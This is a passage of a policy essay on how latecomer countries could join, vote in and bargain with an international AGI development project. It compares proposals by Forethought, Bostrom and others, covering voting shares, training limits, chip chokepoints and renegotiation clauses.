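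All members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries. But Hausenloy and colleagues don't say how members would vote, how they could amend the rules or whether they could leave. They expect weaker states to "meaningfully influence the direction of AI development", but that is hard to judge without a voting rule. They also accept that security may require many states to join the ban but only a few to take part in the research.

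Forethought's 2025 report on Intelsat left membership, voting shares, benefit-sharing and enforcement for later work, but it suggested two tiers, with full access to the technology for a few founders and limited access for everyone else. Intelsat gave all its members free access to its inventions, so latecomers to a two-tier AGI project would get less access than latecomers to Intelsat did.

The philosopher Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests a simpler way to join. One or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to investors worldwide. A country could join at any time by buying shares, perhaps up to 20% of a company, and could presumably leave by selling them.

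The shares would carry different numbers of votes, though. In Bostrom's illustration, anyone could buy class A shares, which would carry one vote each. Only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy class B shares, with 10 votes each, or class C shares, with 1,000. Suppose a latecomer owned 10% of all the shares, all in class A, and a founder owned 1%, all in class C. The latecomer would get ten times the founder's profits but only a hundredth of the founder's votes. Joining late would also cost more, since the share price would rise as investors became surer of success.

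Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the most detailed terms, including a draft treaty, although Forethought expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share sensitive information, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to chipmaking. Other countries, including China, could join by investing and agreeing not to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission. In return they would get votes, a share of the profits and the right to buy advanced chips.

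Non-members would face the same limit on training. If they obeyed it and did not attack members, the project would treat them as "in good standing". It would give them a share of the profits, sell them access to some of its models and promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. It would exclude all other non-members from AI-related trade. A country might therefore have to accept the limit on training, the project's most important rule, whether it joined or not.

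| Proposal | How a latecomer joins | Votes | Benefits | Leaving | Changing the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues, 2023 | Signs the treaty and enforces the ban | Not stated | An equitable share | Not stated | Not stated |
| Forethought, 2025 | Left open, perhaps as a second-tier member | Weighted, with the details left open | Left open | Not stated | Interim rules, then renegotiation |
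| Bostrom, 2025 | Buys shares | By number and class of shares | Profits | Presumably by selling the shares | Company charter and host-country law |
| Forethought, 2026 | Invests and obeys the limit on training | By share of equity | Profits and access to chips | Not stated | Two thirds of votes, with new terms by a deadline |

The missing exit terms matter because a ban on rival projects would have little effect if a country could escape it by leaving. A departing member would presumably lose its votes and profits and still be barred from training its own frontier models.

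### How many votes latecomers would have

In Forethought's 2026 draft, the United States holds 52% of the equity and the eight other founders hold 15% between them. Later members and companies can buy 23%. The remaining 10% goes to countries in good standing, half of it in equal shares and half by population. Votes are allocated by equity, but companies cannot vote.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. They include amending the treaty, excluding an applicant and ruling that a country is not in good standing. The nine founders hold 67%, just over the threshold. Countries outside the founding group could not block an amendment that all the founders supported, even if they held the other 33% and voted together. A 33% share is still more generous than Intelsat's interim rules, which limited later members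 to 17%.

The draft also doesn't settle whether unsold shares count towards the total. If they don't, but the 10% for countries in good standing does, the United States would start with 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could amend the treaty by itself. In Forethought's summary of the plan, amendments would also need the consent of two thirds of the founders, which would prevent this, but the draft treaty omits that condition. The condition would protect the other founders rather than the latecomers.

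Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board. If nearly every country were in good standing, even India, with almost 18% of the world's people, would get only about 0.9% of the equity from the reserved shares, so it would have to buy more to get a seat.

### The same bargain at two dates

The bargaining formula used earlier adds the outsider's fallback to the total with a deal, subtracts the incumbents' fallback, and gives the outsider half of the result. The figures below illustrate how terms could change over time and are not a forecast.

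| | Earlier date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| Total with a deal | 215 | 215 |
| Outsider without a deal | 90 | 60 |
| Incumbents without a deal | 100 | 125 |
| Outsider with a deal | 102.5 | 75 |
| Incumbents with a deal | 112.5 | 140 |
| Outsider's gain from joining | 12.5 | 15 |

The outsider gets 27.5 less if it joins at the later date. Its own worse fallback accounts for 15 of this, and the incumbents' better fallback accounts for 12.5. But joining improves on the outsider's fallback by slightly more than it did at the earlier date, so the outsider would be more eager to sign even though the deal is worse.

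The outsider's fallback would worsen if the leading country withheld its best models, or if AI made the outsider's workers and exports less valuable. It would improve if free models or a rival supplier came close to the frontier. The incumbents' fallback would improve if AI replaced foreign researchers or the United States built its own chip industry, and worsen if important suppliers refused to sell or competitors forced the project to hurry.

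The total is the least realistic figure to hold constant, because AGI could make everyone much richer. Suppose the total rises to 400 and the incumbents' fallback to 250, while the outsider's fallback is 60. The outsider would get 105, slightly more than at the earlier date, but its share of the total would fall from 48% to 26%, leaving it much weaker relative to the incumbents.

If the incumbents knew the figures would move as in the table, they would rather wait and get 140. An early deal is easier to reach when nobody knows who will lead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies this argument to the United States and China, which might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Once one of them has built superintelligence, it no longer has this reason to share. The argument gives others little reason to offer a share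 to a country with no chance of winning the race, since that country has no such chance to give up in return.

### Reasons to expect near-total acceptance

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic cut off foreign access to its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced it was extending access to Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. The government also stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. It later lifted both restrictions.

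Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, see the episode as a reminder of how much other countries depend on American decisions. They call the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives the "frontier premium". If AI advances quickly and this gap is large, they expect the restrictions to be harsher and allies to lobby for some tier of access. An outsider would then have a very poor fallback and would probably accept almost any terms.

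A ban on rival projects would make outsiders' alternative to joining even worse. Britain responded to being outside the club by setting up a rival one in 1960, but under Forethought's draft, outsiders that started their own AGI project would lose their AI-related trade. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which also explores a US-led project with allies and Western companies, suggests that the countries controlling the chip supply could withhold advanced chips from any country that became an unregulated "compute haven".

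The project might also need outsiders less than older clubs did. WTO members wanted to sell to China. AGI, as Forethought defines it, could do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people, so its owners would have little need for foreign labour. They would perhaps also have less need for foreign customers if members' own economies were growing very fast. They would still want raw materials, which AI can't replace.

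Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a more extreme case, in which AGI quickly leads to superintelligence. The project might then automate more than 99% of the economy, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone from catching up. This is speculative, but outsiders would then have almost nothing to bargain with.

The central rule, a promise not to train frontier models, would also meet little domestic opposition in the many countries that have no frontier AI company. But if the project also demanded free elections and independent courts, some rulers would probably refuse those conditions, as Mečiar did in Slovakia, however much their countries stood to lose.

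### What outsiders could still withhold

Forethought suggests that if the United States refused to share control of AGI, countries essential to chipmaking, such as the Netherlands, could threaten to cut off US supplies or to supply China instead. Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend finding such chokepoints because these are valuable in almost every scenario they consider.

But founders would have most of this leverage. Forethought proposes inviting the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany to found the project because they matter to chipmaking, so the countries that join later would mostly be ones that don't control a chokepoint. Taiwan is the exception, because Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. Taiwan would be an unusually valuable latecomer, but its dependence on American protection would limit how hard it could bargain.

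The suppliers' leverage may not last, either. Forethought notes that it could weaken once the United States had its own chip industry, or enough chips to develop AGI. But a project that wanted to keep expanding would still need new chips, so the suppliers would probably lose their leverage gradually.

Energy and land give countries less power because many places can offer them. A host country could seize the data centres on its territory, as Bostrom points out, but it would gain little if the owner could disable the machines remotely. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), the economist Cristina Caffarra rejects the idea that Europe should offer permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks in exchange for access to American models. She expects closer integration with American AI companies to lead to "further capture". Her warning applies best to a country that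 builds the data centres first and has no way to enforce its access to the models later.

Countries could also forbid their citizens to work for the project. That would hurt the project while it still needed foreign researchers, but the ban would be hard to enforce against people already living abroad and would matter less as AI took over more of the research.

A large market offers another kind of leverage. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examines places that have no frontier developer but can influence how companies deploy AI. It notes that a company can give European customers all the documentation the EU requires and offer much less elsewhere, at little extra cost, because the expensive part is building the model. So a country may win better treatment for its citizens without changing the rules for anyone else.

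*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that democracies jointly make access to their markets conditional on verifiable safety standards. A developer would find this harder to ignore, but only while it needed customers in those democracies.

Middle powers would generally do better by bargaining together. Forethought recommends that a group of democracies form a coalition before approaching the United States, much as European governments did over Intelsat. If a joint refusal at the later date in the example lowered the incumbents' fallback from 125 to 105, the outsiders would get 85 instead of 75.

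Support for coordination among middle powers is growing. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China on its own, but that together they can preserve some choice. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls for Britain to help organise them. Gideon Rachman is more pessimistic in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026). He considers smaller nations already dangerously dependent and expects AI to make this worse.

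The main difficulty would be keeping the group together. The United States could offer one country early access or a founding seat, and each country would have a reason to accept before the others did. Even the Netherlands signed Pax Silica's standard text, so there is little sign yet that governments are willing to hold out.

### Open models and a rival bloc

Open-weight models are AI models that anyone can download and run. A later ban can't reliably remove the copies, so an outsider that refused to join the project would still have at least these models to use. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* also argues that limits on chips will eventually become ineffective, because more efficient algorithms will let developers reach a dangerous level of capability with fewer chips.

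How much free models help a country outside the project depends on how far they lag behind the best ones. If they are nearly as good, the country may not need to join. If the project has AGI and the free models are several generations behind, a country that relies on them could still lose most of its industries to members. An effective ban would also prevent new open models at the frontier, so the old ones would gradually become less useful.

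China is the most plausible sponsor of a rival project, but its computing power is limited. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. They estimated the centre's power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then worked out which Huawei chips it probably held.

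This was about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

The 7% figure compares two sites, not two countries, and Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger. Chip production is a better guide to what China could offer other countries, but it also suggests a large gap. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei is also short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

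China could still attract governments that want useful AI more than AGI. Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a tool rather than achieve AGI as such. China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that would not require members to share political values, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026). Western arrangements tie AI governance to human rights and democracy, so the Chinese club would suit governments that might refuse a democratic club's conditions.

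But members of a rival club would also want hardware. Shilov (2026) reported in September, in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips worldwide. For now, then, a rival club would only modestly improve most outsiders' bargaining position. It would matter more if China caught up in chips or if its models stayed close to American ones despite the shortage.

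### Why founders might want willing members

Founders may offer good terms even to countries whose economic help they don't need. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that a ban on rival projects works better when more countries take part. Forethought wants non-members to benefit so that they have less reason to steal models, cut corners on safety or risk a war.

This reasoning favours countries that could do serious damage, such as nuclear powers or states with skilled hackers, because they can demand something for their cooperation. A peaceful country with few computers poses no such threat. Poorer countries might still benefit if the founders wanted to look legitimate, as poorer countries did when the United States was using Intelsat to compete for their goodwill.

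The wording of an agreement can also give a state leverage. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a treaty that restricts AI until governments set up a joint development project. If the treaty says the project must include a particular state, that state could keep the restrictions in force by refusing to join. Founders could avoid this by requiring a minimum number of members instead of naming any.

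### Signing, complying and having a say

A country with no frontier AI could sign the ban and obey it for years without effort. We would learn more from its behaviour once it had the means to cheat. Hausenloy and colleagues would monitor chips and large training runs, which are fairly easy to detect. They accept that better algorithms would weaken this method, and suggest lowering the permitted amount of computing over time. But a lower limit would affect a larger number of ordinary companies and universities, so members would find the rules more burdensome just as cheating became easier.

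The project would keep much of its leverage after a country joined, unlike the EU with Hungary, because it could still withhold models and chips from a member that broke the rules. The cut-off in June 2026 suggests that it could do this quickly. Members might therefore comply with ordinary rules better than EU members do. But a government that thought its survival depended on having its own AGI might risk any penalty.

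Existing members might also break the rules. Forethought proposes dividing the encrypted models among the founders and giving each founding government access to switches that could shut down the data centres. These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing control. Later members would have neither protection, so they would have to rely on the smaller founders to defend them.

Latecomers would probably find it harder to gain influence than to sign or comply. China became more powerful in the WTO as its market grew. Forethought recommends fixed voting weights because, if votes depended on population, a country might use AGI to increase its population very rapidly, perhaps with digital citizens, and take over the project. But fixed weights would also prevent a latecomer from gaining votes through ordinary growth, and it would not have a veto like the one Britain used to win its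 budget rebate.

### Whether there would be time to renegotiate

Britain waited 11 years for that rebate, and Intelsat's permanent rules took effect nine years after the interim ones. Forethought's draft would replace its interim terms within five years of the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. Five years is quick for a major treaty, but Forethought also considers a world in which economic output doubles every year. Output would then be 32 times larger after five years, and if most of the growth took place inside the project, its members might no longer need anything from the latecomers.

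Forethought acknowledges that if the United States expects its dominance in AI to grow, it may be less willing to give up later influence than it was with Intelsat. In that case, latecomers should also be wary of renegotiation. In the two-date example, reopening the deal at the later date would cut the outsider's payoff from 102.5 to 75. An outsider that expects to become weaker should want permanent terms early, if it can trust the incumbents to keep them.

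AI might progress more slowly than this, and competitors might catch up soon after the first AGI, which Forethought includes among the possible outcomes. Latecomers could then use the five years to build alliances and find other suppliers, as Intelsat's members eventually did. AI could also help negotiators draft and compare proposals, although parliaments would still need time to ratify the result.

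### Clauses that could protect latecomers

Latecomers that want a fixed date for renegotiation should also ask what happens if the talks fail. Forethought's draft has no provision for this, so the interim terms would presumably continue and the United States would have little reason to compromise. The treaty could instead set a default, such as reducing the American share to 40%, the limit in Intelsat's permanent rules, unless members agreed on something else. It could also bar new terms that would leave any latecomer with fewer votes or benefits. Under the draft, an expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AGI had arrived. Latecomers would want to help choose the committee, since its decision would start the five-year period.

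Special duties on a new member, such as extra inspections or a limit on how many chips it could buy, could expire on a fixed date. Given the dispute over China's anti-dumping clause, latecomers should insist that the treaty also describe the normal treatment that begins on that date. The treaty should require incumbents to win a vote to extend a duty, so that the latecomer does not have to win a case to end it.

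Equal votes after a set period could mean one vote per country, or the same voting formula for everyone. Forethought opposes one vote per country because about 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. A shared formula is more realistic. For example, after ten years a latecomer could have the right to buy shares and votes on the same terms as a founder. This would be closer to the EU's practice of giving new members full votes when they join.

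Even a much smaller change would help. If one percentage point of the votes in Forethought's draft moved from the United States to later members, countries outside the founding group could hold up to 34%. Together they could then block amendments, as long as companies had not bought much of the equity. The United States would still have a majority for ordinary decisions.

Founders could also reserve founding seats for countries that can't join at the beginning. The price could stay close to what the founders paid, plus interest, so that a poor country would not pay more just because the project had succeeded. Such seats would be especially valuable in a body where founders have vetoes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty meant to stop development, would begin with an Executive Council of only the United States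 and China, each able to veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body. A country without a reserved seat on such a council would need both members to agree to let it in.

No court could easily force a project with superintelligence to keep these promises, so latecomers may want technical guarantees as well. Bostrom describes data centres that run only while enough countries keep sending them signed messages. Suppose nine countries hold keys and the data centres need messages from at least four. At least six countries would then have to stop sending messages to shut the data centres down. Giving some of the keys to latecomers would protect them better than a written promise, unless the project could secretly build data centres without the mechanism.

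### Why incumbents would resist

Founders would have good reasons, especially security, to refuse some of these clauses. Bostrom doubts that a joint project with staff from all over the world could keep its models from being stolen before they were safe. A hostile government might join to learn the project's methods or to delay its work while continuing its own. Shared switches would add to this danger, because countries that could stop an abuse of power could also stop useful safety research.

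Forethought is also reluctant to give much formal power to authoritarian states. It cites a survey in which 64% of people across 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to take part in an AGI project. It is reasonable to worry about giving a dictator a veto over superintelligence, but public opinion is weak evidence of how governments would vote on AI, and a democratic founder could become authoritarian later.

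Founders might object to the price of reserved seats as well. If countries could join later on the founders' terms, many would wait to see whether the project worked and leave others to take the risk. Charging latecomers interest on the original price would only partly compensate for this, so founders would probably insist on a closing date. They could also reasonably keep seats open only for countries that obeyed the ban on training from the start.

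Some security concerns are about access to technology rather than votes. A latecomer could receive profits and vote on treaty amendments without getting copies of the models or sending staff to the laboratory. Voting is harder to separate from access when members decide whether to release a model, because governments would need test results to vote sensibly, and those results might show a hostile member how to misuse the model. The project could let a few officials from each country read the results under supervision, but latecomers would then have to trust that the founders had shown them everything.
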